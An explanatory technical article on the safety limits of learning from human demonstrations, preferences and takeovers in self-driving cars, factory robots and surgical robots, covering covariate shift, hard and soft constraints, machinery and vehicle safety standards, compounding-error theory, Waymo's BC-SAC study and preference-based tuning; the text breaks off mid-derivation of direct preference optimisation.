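# Safety limits on learning from human demonstrations and feedback in self-driving cars, factory robots and surgical robots

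## What people teach these machines, and what counts as a hard safety limit

Self-driving cars, factory robots and surgical robots increasingly learn how to act from people. Engineers record skilled people at work, ask people which of two behaviours they prefer, or log the moments when a human supervisor takes control, and train the machine's software on these records. This approach suits tasks that nobody can write down as rules, such as merging into traffic, but it fits badly with safety requirements. Training improves an average score over the data, and common cases dominate that average. Safety requirements allow almost no violations and mostly concern events that are rare in the data.

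Take a car on a residential street where a delivery van stands at the kerb. The function that maps what the car senses (camera images, its own speed) to what it does (steer, brake, accelerate) is its *policy*. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to reproduce what people did in such situations. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, every recorded moment is a question with a known answer: given this image, the driver steered two degrees to the left. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how developers refine driving policies, write the objective as

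minimise (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is what the car observed at moment i, yᵢ is what the human driver did, π is the policy, and L measures the mismatch between the two actions. The 1/N is where the trouble starts. Suppose the data hold a million moments, and ten of them show a child stepping out from behind a van. Even if the policy's error in those ten is a hundred times its usual error, they contribute only about a tenth of one per cent of the total. The average still looks excellent. The child behind the van is a *rare dangerous situation*, one too infrequent for the training data to cover well, in which an error can cause serious harm.

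*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The policy acts, a program scores the outcome with a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the van example, an engineer might give points for progress down the street and subtract a large number for a collision. A formula for passing the van considerately is harder to write, so people judge examples, and engineers use their judgments to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then use the predicted rating as its reward.

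A trained system's *learned objective* is the goal it in effect pursues, which may not match what its teachers meant. If every driver in the data who slowed beside a van was on a narrow street, the policy may have learned to slow for narrow streets rather than for vans. The car would then pass a van on a wide road without slowing.

### Demonstrations, preference labels and takeovers

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as pairs of observation and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) names Pomerleau's ALVINN and a later NVIDIA system as early policies that learned to drive from camera images. It recommends imitating demonstrations where a reward is hard to design or trial and error would be unsafe.

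The recording captures a driver's actions but not the reasons for them. When a driver passes the van at a distance of one metre, the data don't show whether a metre was the least she would accept, a habit, or a generous margin that day. Yang and colleagues also note that recovery behaviour is scarce in expert logs. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so they seldom demonstrate how to get out of it. A policy's small errors can therefore lead it into situations missing from its training data, where its errors can compound. This mismatch between training data and the situations a policy meets is known as *covariate shift*. Closeness to the expert's path is also a crude measure of quality, because two paths can be equally close to it even if one includes needless hard braking.

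A *preference label* is a person's judgement that one behaviour is better than another, or a score for a single behaviour. The record consists of the situation, the candidate behaviours and the verdict. Engineers either fit a reward model to many such verdicts or adjust the policy directly to make the preferred behaviour more likely. Preference labels are useful because people can often judge driving that they could not specify. But a verdict does not include the rater's reason. A rater who picks the first clip over the second may have disliked a near miss or merely a jerky stop, and the preferred clip may itself be unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, calls learning a reward from human feedback error-prone because people find it hard to convey safety limits alongside everything else they care about, especially limits that apply only under certain conditions or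 seldom come up. For example, comparisons of cars passing vans on empty streets do not show how a car should pass a van when a child is nearby.

A *takeover* occurs when a human supervisor takes control from the machine or corrects it. A log of the takeover can record the situation, the action the machine proposed and the action the human took instead. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train on such records both as demonstrations to copy and as preference pairs in which the human's action is preferred to the machine's. These records are valuable because they come from situations that the machine itself brought about.

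The log doesn't record what would have happened without the takeover, so a nervous grab at the wheel looks the same as one that saved a life. Long stretches without a takeover are also ambiguous, because the supervisor may have approved or may not have been looking. Cai and colleagues point out that many such methods require a person to watch all of the training, predict where the machine is heading and step in at once, which is a heavy mental load.

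### Hard and soft constraints

Engineers state a safety limit by writing a constraint, because behaviour alone doesn't specify one. A driver who always leaves a metre of space, for example, hasn't shown that a metre is the limit. A *hard constraint* must hold in every case covered by stated assumptions, and nobody may trade it against performance. A *soft constraint* is a penalty or an average limit that can be traded off during training against other goals, such as arriving sooner.

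Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) express the difference in symbols in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. Let c be positive when the machine exceeds its limit and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, c could be one metre minus the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

- Hard: c ≤ 0 at every time step.
- Probabilistic: Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every time step. With p = 1 this is the hard constraint again.
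- Soft: c ≤ ε, with a penalty that grows as ε grows; or a limit on the expected total over a whole run, E[Σ c] ≤ d.

For the last of these, engineers commonly use a *cost function*, which scores how unsafe a state or action is and stays separate from the reward for doing the task. (Control engineers also use the term for the score of the task itself.) An average limit can still allow dangerous behaviour. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends within a metre of a pedestrian, and the limit is an average of 0.1 seconds per trip. A car meets this limit if it spends a tenth of a second that close to somebody on every trip, or if it behaves perfectly on 99 trips and spends ten seconds beside a pedestrian on the hundredth.

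*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety over an entire run, requiring the machine to stay inside its safe set from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ. This is much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each decision has a 0.999999 probability of staying within the limit, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in that hour is about 3.5 per cent. A limit on average cost is not equivalent to a whole-run guarantee, though a strict enough limit can imply one. For example, if the expected number of violations per run is below 0.001, the probability that a run contains any violation is also below 0.001.

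*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that hard constraints are inadequate where chance plays a part, because the probability of a violation can rarely reach zero. The objection is fair, but a hard limit guarantees safety only under stated assumptions, so it still leaves risk when they fail. Robust control, one of the older methods that Brunke and colleagues review, guarantees its result for every disturbance up to a known bound. For example, engineers could guarantee that a car never hits a pedestrian who moves at less than three metres a second and whom the sensors detect twenty metres away, but that guarantee would not cover a sprinting child.

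Hard constraints also have drawbacks. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with a collision, but notes that they need accurate models, a calculation that has a safe solution, and some tolerance for excessive caution. Soft constraints are enough for exploration in simulation, or for violations the machine can recover from, such as a slight overspeed. The review advises combining the two, with soft penalties during training and a *safety filter* in operation, which is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a limit.

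### Failure rates and integrity levels

What the limit is, how reliably the machine enforces it, and what assumptions it depends on are separate questions, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another. For example, a car's limit might be to stay a metre from pedestrians. Reliability includes how often the brakes fail to respond to a stop command. The limit may also assume that the detector sees the pedestrian and that the road is dry, so even very reliable brakes won't protect a child the detector misses. Some of these assumptions are part of the *operating conditions*, the stated places, speeds, weather or tasks for which designers intend a system. In driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain.

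Factory engineering has precise numbers for reliability. ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each safety function (for example, "stop the blade when the door opens") from performance level a to e. Each level covers a range of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) and the *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), give the same ranges.

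| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure per this much continuous operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure here is one that would stop the protection from working when someone needed it, even if no accident has happened. Designers choose the level based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In Lundteigen's example, the operator of a circular saw occasionally opens the door to clear shavings. The injury could be fatal, but the blade is clearly visible and there is room to step back, so the door switch and its circuit need level d. DGUV assigns level e to a paper-cutting guillotine because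 the operator's hands go under the knife in every cycle and the knife drops too fast to dodge.

These failure rates are based on data about parts. For example, a tenth of switches like the one in the saw example are expected to have failed dangerously after 20 million operations. No comparable figure exists for a neural network's decisions. The rates cover random hardware faults, while the standard relies on measures to avoid and control design faults, including software faults. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the software section of the current edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A level e rating for a robot arm's emergency stop doesn't cover the arm's policy, which may still output a dangerous movement command every hour.

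ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses integrity levels for a different purpose. They run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and determine how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and check whatever prevents a given hazard. The level depends on the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, considers it one of the standard's strengths that it ranks hazards separately from any failure rate.

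Because the rating accounts for exposure, a life-threatening hazard that nobody can control gets level D if the situation is common but only level A if it is very rare. Lowering the level for rare situations is reasonable for a worn cable, which is no more likely to snap in an unusual situation than in an ordinary one. It is less justified for a learned policy, which is more likely to fail in unusual situations.

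### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right for the intended use. If the specification demands that the car brake for any pedestrian within a metre of its path, test runs can verify the braking. Validation must establish whether a metre is enough when the pedestrian is a running child, which no number of successful braking tests can settle. (Machinery standards use "validation" more narrowly, for the final demonstration that a control system meets all the requirements placed on it.) According to DGUV, safety functions reduce risk only if somebody defined them correctly at the outset. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849 accordingly calls for designers to write down each function's trigger, the reaction that leads to a safe state and the permitted response time, and to review that specification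 before design begins.

A policy trained on demonstrations has no such document. The recordings serve as its specification, even though they have gaps. Moreover, ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, and a policy that runs exactly as trained but misjudges the child has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Developers therefore need a wider, structured argument, called a *safety case*, with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of it covers what the machine should do when something goes wrong. Stopping, the obvious response, does not work equally well in cars, factories and surgery.

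### Whether the machine can safely stop

A car can hurt its passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. At 30 metres per second it travels 15 metres in half a second, and if it stops in a fast lane it becomes an obstacle. Driving standards therefore use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stopped state that depends on the circumstances. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which may steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which may have to stop at once. ISO (2024) distinguishes stopping straight ahead, stopping within the lane and stopping on the shoulder. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a proposed hierarchy of stopping places that includes an active traffic lane, a wide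 shoulder and a parking lot.

A factory arm mainly endangers the workers within its reach, whom it can strike or crush in a fraction of a second. Stopping the arm usually protects them, and the engineering for this is mature. The controls can cut power to the motors, brake first and then cut power, or brake and hold position under power. However, a raised load may fall when the motors lose power, so vertical axes need brakes, and a trapped worker may need the machine to reverse. A humanoid robot would topple if it lost power, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state as standing still in balance.

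A surgical robot works inside a patient who cannot move away, and a cut vessel can bleed heavily within seconds. If an instrument is clamping that vessel, letting go restarts the bleeding, while freezing in place may keep the surgeon from reaching it. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes a research system for kidney surgery with two separate stops. An assistant can make the arms ignore further commands and hold the tools still, and can separately unplug the electric cutting tool. In ordinary robot-assisted surgery, the fallback is the human team. *The Emerging Role of Robotics in Pelvic Exenteration Surgery* reports that staff can detach the widely used da Vinci robot from the patient in under 15 seconds. *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) describes a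 robot that shut down mid-operation at a Japanese hospital. Because the surgeons could still operate without the robot, they finished by conventional keyhole surgery, and the patient recovered without complications. The paper also reports 53 malfunctions of various kinds in 678 robot-assisted operations at the hospital.

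## Why a policy copied from people fails in rare situations

Covariate shift usually starts with an error too small to notice. Suppose engineers clone a policy from careful drivers who keep to the middle of their lane. On a gentle bend, the policy steers half a degree too little. After a second at city speed, the car is about 15 centimetres too close to the kerb. The camera image now differs a little from nearly everything in the training data, so the policy's next steering error is likely to be larger. As the car drifts further, the images differ more from the training data and the errors grow until a wheel hits the kerb. A human driver would have corrected the drift without thinking, but the recordings contain few such corrections.

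Ordinary training doesn't reveal the problem because it treats each recorded moment as independent, whereas on the road a car's actions affect what it observes next. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, describes this as a gap between *open-loop* training and *closed-loop* driving. A policy can therefore match the recordings closely and still drive badly. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, success in operation depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the machine meets.

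A policy can also face an unfamiliar situation that its own errors didn't cause, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. If it then brakes late and swerves, its errors add to the problem, leaving the car at an angle across the lane and close to a person. Hardly any demonstration contains that state, and the car has perhaps a second to recover.

### How quickly errors can add up

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, in an analysis that *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) calls foundational. Say that the policy makes a mistake with probability e at each step, measured in situations that the expert visits, and that the task lasts T steps. Every step that goes wrong costs 1. If the machine recovered at once from each mistake, the expected cost would be e × T. In the worst case it never recovers. After the first mistake it is in unfamiliar territory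 and goes wrong at every remaining step. A mistake at the first step then costs T, a mistake at the next step costs T − 1, and so on, which gives at most

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

or, leaving out constants, something on the order of e × T².

If e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the chance of at least one mistake is about 9.5 per cent. The expected number of bad steps is 0.1 with instant recovery. Without recovery, the sum above comes to about 5, and the usual form of the bound, e × T², gives 10. Doubling the drive to twenty seconds doubles the expected number of bad steps with instant recovery but quadruples the bound, to 40. The classic remedy is DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as running the policy, asking the expert for the right action in the states the policy reaches, and retraining.

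The bound describes a worst case, and later results are more encouraging for some problems. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues in which the error of behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The result assumes a suitable training loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. It suits tasks with discrete choices, such as chess, where a copied move either matches the expert's or doesn't.

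### Why steering is harder to copy than chess

A steering angle can take any value in a range. With enough examples, a policy may come within a thousandth of a degree of the driver's angle, but it will almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the older proofs in effect count any mismatch as a mistake, so e equals 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

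They therefore studied continuous actions directly, under conditions that look easy. The expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve no chance. The system is *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of any push dies away by a constant factor per step, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learner has the expert's recordings but doesn't know the system's dynamics, that is, how it responds to actions. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that some systems of this kind defeat every "simple" imitator. A simple imitator's action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any randomness is the same in all states. On at least one such system its error in operation is at least

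C × min(1.05^H × ε, c)

where H is the number of steps, ε is the scale of the error that a good learner achieves on the expert's own data, and C and c don't depend on H. Over 100 steps the factor 1.05^H is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000, until the error reaches the cap c. It makes no difference how the learner uses the recordings, or whether it also knows the cost it should minimise.

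If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor over H steps becomes 2^H, which passes a million after 20 steps. This applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, not just to simple imitators, provided that the system has enough dimensions.

The proof relies on two systems that produce identical demonstrations. A stripped-down example has a single number x, the machine's deviation from its intended path, and the rule

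next x = s × 1.1 × x + u

where u is the correction that the policy applies and s is either +1 or −1. The expert knows s and keeps x at zero, so the recordings look the same either way. Close to zero, any smooth policy that leaves x = 0 alone behaves like u = k × x for some number k. If s is +1, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 + k, and if s is −1, by −1.1 + k. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the deviation at once in the first system but multiplies it by −2.2 in the other. Choosing k = 0 lets it grow by a tenth per step in both. Every other choice makes it grow faster than that in one of them.

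The system in that example is unstable. The proof for stable systems needs at least two dimensions and uses a pair of systems in which doing nothing would be safe. The demonstrations show the expert acting along one direction, and any smooth policy that copies those actions makes one of the two systems unstable along the other direction. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated these systems, the policy's errors in operation rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because a stable system damps their effects.

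These theorems prove that such systems exist, but not that any particular car or robot arm is one. They also assume that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. Engineers who know how a machine responds can rule out policies that would destabilise it. They know well how a car responds to steering, but much less well how a driver responds to being cut off or how soft tissue responds to a scalpel.

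### Ways around the exponential growth

Collecting more varied demonstrations can help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the expert's states are spread out enough, rather than bunched along a perfect path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a practical way to get this spread. Small random disturbances are added while the expert is in control, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. Adding disturbances is easy in a simulator and reasonable for a robot arm in a cage, but few people would agree to random jolts of the steering wheel in traffic or of an instrument inside a patient.

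*Action chunking* instead changes the policy so that it outputs several actions at once, which the machine carries out before running the policy again. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. A factory arm that receives position commands roughly meets this condition, because its low-level controller pulls it towards each commanded position. A car meets it less well, because a steering wheel held half a degree off steadily takes the car out of its lane.

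Researchers disagree about why chunking helps. A common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested policies that make a new decision at every step but from a slightly old observation, and found that they performed about as well as chunked ones. It attributes the reduced compounding to predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states. Whichever explanation is right, chunking makes the machine react late. With eight actions per chunk and ten actions a second, a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 11 metres before it responds to a child.

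A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so its randomness can vary from state to state. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, diffusion policies compounded errors less than plain behaviour cloning, and chunking improved them further. A coin-tossing policy for the one-number example shows how randomness can help. At each step it applies either +1.1x or −1.1x. Half the time this cancels the deviation exactly, and half the time it multiplies its size by 2.2. After five steps the deviation has vanished in 31 runs out of 32, but in the other it is more than 50 times its original size. Real diffusion policies needn't behave this way. Still, a method that improves nearly every run but makes large errors in a few could perform very well on average and fail a safety requirement.

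### Copying the wrong cause

Some errors occur because the policy learns the wrong cue. A driver's next action usually resembles the last one. For example, a car waiting at a red light is almost always still stopped a tenth of a second later. A policy can therefore predict most of the recorded actions by continuing whatever the car was just doing, but it may then fail to move when the light turns green. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action rather than on what causes it. When the policy copies its own past motion, they also call this the *copycat problem*.

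Tests on recorded drives can hide a policy's reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*. If a test gives the policy the same destination as the recorded driver, the other cars' recorded movements can guide it along the right route, and it would look as if the policy were heading for the destination on its own.

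Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop test that breaks this link. They took 3,888 real scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving records, and kept the first second of motion. Then they searched the map for other goals, about as far away as the original, that the car could plausibly have reached by changing lane, turning or driving straight on. This produced 9,096 scenarios in which the same history leads to different goals. They also replaced the recorded traffic with rule-based cars that react to the vehicle in front.

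| Training and goals | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, original goals | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, varied goals | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, varied goals | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both combined, varied goals | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The imitation policy proposed six paths at each step, and the test helped it reach the varied goals by picking whichever path ended nearest the goal. When the policy followed its own most probable path instead, it reached only 20.6 per cent of the goals. One would expect this drop from a policy that extrapolates from its past, though some of it may simply reflect that nobody had trained this policy to head for a given goal.

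In tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding reinforcement learning to an imitation policy helped the car reach far more goals, but it also doubled the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road, from 24.5 to 49.1 per cent. They conclude that the combined policy is both safer and more adaptable, but these results support the claim about adaptability better than the claim about safety. Part of the increase arose because the imitation policy got stuck more often, and a stuck car rarely hits anything. Among runs that didn't get stuck, about 50 per cent of the combined policy's still ended in a collision or off the road, compared with about 44 per cent of the imitation policy's. Making the penalties for both five times as heavy reduced off-road runs slightly but increased collisions. The reinforcement learning used only about 10,000 scenes, so longer training might improve the results.

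The collision figures also need careful reading, because the simulator itself causes many of the crashes. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths among the rule-based cars, 17.6 per cent of the original scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 0.1 per cent with the recorded traffic.

### Waymo's study of imitation with a crash penalty

Waymo had tried the same combination on far more data three years earlier. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used over 100,000 miles of driving from a fleet in San Francisco. They cut it into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

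Since rarity is hard to measure directly, Lu and colleagues used difficulty as a stand-in. People labelled examples from simulated drives by one of Waymo's planners, marking about 5,600 as a collision or near miss and 80,000 as neither. A classifier trained on these labels then predicted how likely the planner was to have a collision or near miss in any recorded segment. The team ranked 4 million further segments by this score and made separate training and test sets from the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent.

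Apart from a term that encourages some variety in the actions, the policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first part is the total reward R that the policy collects when it drives in simulation, with γ giving later rewards less weight. The second part, behaviour cloning, rises as the policy π assigns higher probability to the recorded driver's action a in state s. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. Both guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but the policy learns mainly from the reward where they are scarce.

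The reward contains only two penalties, both soft constraints. The collision penalty is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, so it is zero beyond a metre and falls to −1 at contact. The off-road penalty begins a metre inside the road edge and reaches its minimum of −2 a metre outside it. The policy learns everything else about good driving from the demonstrations.

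The results below show the share of test segments with a collision or an off-road event for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver, over all test segments.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Route progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
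| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy is trained in a simulator to produce drives that a second network cannot distinguish from human ones. This was the strongest imitation method in the study. On the hardest cases, BC-SAC had over 38 per cent fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55 per cent fewer than plain behaviour cloning. The advantage shrinks as the segments get easier. Over all segments, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, although the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less of the route, so some of its safety may come from driving less far. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance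 without a large loss of safety, but a large reward made performance worse.

An important weakness of the simulation is that other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. If the car slowed down where the human hadn't, the vehicle behind drove into it. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by type. A replayed road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording in 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. An attentive human driver behind the car would have avoided many of those crashes. But the simulation can also make the policy look safer than it is, because the policy never had to cope with a driver who brakes, swerves or speeds up in response to it. The short segments limit the problem but don't remove it.

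Even the best policy failed in about one in 39 of the hardest ten-second segments. Lu and colleagues list explicit safety constraints as future work. Bronstein and colleagues, also at Waymo, say more firmly that any imitation model used for planning needs additional measures to enforce hard constraints such as collision avoidance.

### Training on failures

A penalty for crashes teaches the policy what to avoid only in situations where its own trial and error leads to a crash. Another approach gives the policy examples of failures. *DriveDPO* (2025), a method that refines policies using preferences between paths, illustrates a flaw in ordinary imitation, which scores a path by its distance from the human's. Suppose the human driver braked hard behind a stopping car. A path that ends two metres beyond hers and one that ends two metres short of it get the same score, but the first may cause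 a rear-end collision, while the second is usually harmless.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) introduces BeyondDrive, which uses this asymmetry for training. A generator produces dangerous paths that stay close to the expert's, and a sampling procedure keeps it from repeating the same kind of failure. The training loss pulls the policy's path towards the expert's and pushes it away from the dangerous ones. BeyondDrive scored 89.7 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a policy plans four seconds of driving from real sensor data and a simulator scores the plan for safety, progress and comfort.

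Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, build on the idea but look up the dangerous paths instead of generating them. For each training scene, they search a library of about 16,000 paths for those that stay, on average, within a metre of the human's path but score zero in the simulator. They discard any closer than 0.3 metres. The margin for error is often small, since 85.8 per cent of the training samples had at least one such dangerous path nearby. The policy incurs a penalty only when its path comes close to the dangerous one. If the dangerous path lies 0.8 metres from the human's, the penalty starts when the policy's path comes within 0.72 metres of the dangerous path, so a perfect copy of the human's path incurs none.

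The benefit was modest. On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the method scored 40.4, about 4 per cent above the best comparable planner, and on ordinary scenes it scored 93.3 against 92.9. A simulator with replayed traffic determines which paths count as failures, so the training labels have the same weakness as Waymo's study.

Engineers can also train a policy on corrections to its own mistakes. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ran a trained policy on its training scenes and matched each plan that collided or left the road with a similar human path that was safe in that scene. It trained the policy on these corrections, then applied reinforcement learning with a layered reward. Plans that pass the safety checks score at least 2 and plans that fail score at most 1, so progress can't make up for a collision. The overall NAVSIM score rose from 87.7 to 91.7. Most of the gain came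 from staying on the road, which improved from 95.8 to 98.2, and from progress, which improved from 81.1 to 87.2. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.6 to 98.7.

Recordings of real crashes don't show what the driver should have done, so a planner can't learn to avoid crashes by copying them. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, generated 1,902 crash scenarios from text descriptions and discarded those that no path in their library could avoid. Their planner learned to predict how a simulator would score each path, rather than to imitate a driver. It beat earlier planners by 56 per cent on collision-prone scenarios. However, the 200 test scenarios came from the same generator as the training set, so the result doesn't show how the planner would handle kinds of crashes the generator never produces.

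### Whether more data alone would solve the problem

Collecting more data is a reasonable response to these failures. *Physical AI* notes that human demonstrations have solved tasks on which competing reinforcement learning methods failed, and recommends looking for gaps in the data and other specific causes before blaming imitation itself. A larger fleet of cars will also record more rare events, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

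Collecting more of the same driving data leaves the proportions of common and rare cases unchanged, so common cases still dominate the average error that training minimises. The new data also repeats the same correlations, so causal confusion remains. Careful drivers still avoid the states from which a policy needs to learn to recover. *CoIRL-AD*, which combines imitation and reinforcement learning without an interactive simulator, must learn from datasets that contain little variety of behaviour because expert actions dominate them.

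The theorems of Simchowitz and colleagues show how sharply the need for demonstrations can grow with the length of a task. Suppose that the error on the expert's data falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, which is one of the cases they cover. In their stable construction, keeping the guaranteed minimum error steady over 100 additional steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations. In their unstable construction, ten additional steps take about 1,000 times as many. Real systems may need far fewer, but if a machine does behave like this, collecting more recordings of the same kind cannot realistically solve the problem.

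In Lu and colleagues' tests, behaviour cloning trained on all 6.4 million segments failed in 9.74 per cent of the hardest test segments. When it was trained on only 400,000 difficult segments, a sixteenth as many, it failed in 5.79 per cent. With only the 40,000 most difficult, the rate rose again to 7.66 per cent. The choice of situations mattered more than the amount of data, until too little data remained to learn from. *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* similarly warns that imitation planners can reach a point where more data stops helping. However, difficult cases must be recorded before they can be selected, and a fleet must drive enormous distances to observe even a few of the rarest crashes.

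*DriveZero* (2026) uses no human trajectories at all. It trains a driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, then trains a camera-only policy on examples from that driver. This removes the limits of human logs, including the shortage of recoveries from mistakes, because a simulated driver can make as many mistakes as training requires. However, the simulator's designers then have to supply what the logs lacked, including realistic behavior by children.

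## What ratings and preferences can teach about danger

Preference learning turns people's choices between pairs of driving clips into the numerical reward that reinforcement learning needs.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual starting point is a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each clip a hidden reward r and assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

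P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal rewards mean a 50 per cent chance of preferring A. A gap of 1 means 73 per cent and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. A neural network, the reward model, supplies r, and training adjusts the network to minimise

−(1/M) Σ log σ(r(winnerᵢ) − r(loserᵢ))

over M comparisons. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum. The same gap the wrong way round adds 2.13.

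Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the preferences the model predicts, because only the differences between rewards matter. The rewards therefore have no natural zero that separates acceptable from unacceptable driving.

Engineers then tune the policy to collect high predicted rewards while staying close to the policy they started from, π_ref, which usually comes from imitation. They maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), where y is a behaviour such as a path, KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective is

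π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the imitation policy passes the van too closely one time in ten, and the reward model scores a wide pass 4.6 higher than a close one. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of a wide pass by 99, so the car still passes too closely about once in 890 times. With β = 0.5, it does so about once in 88,000 times, but a lower β also lets the policy move further towards any behaviour that the reward model overrates. At either setting, tuning is a soft constraint, because it makes close passes rarer without ruling them out.

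*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the last equation for r and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that engineers can apply to the policy itself:

−log σ(β [log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))])

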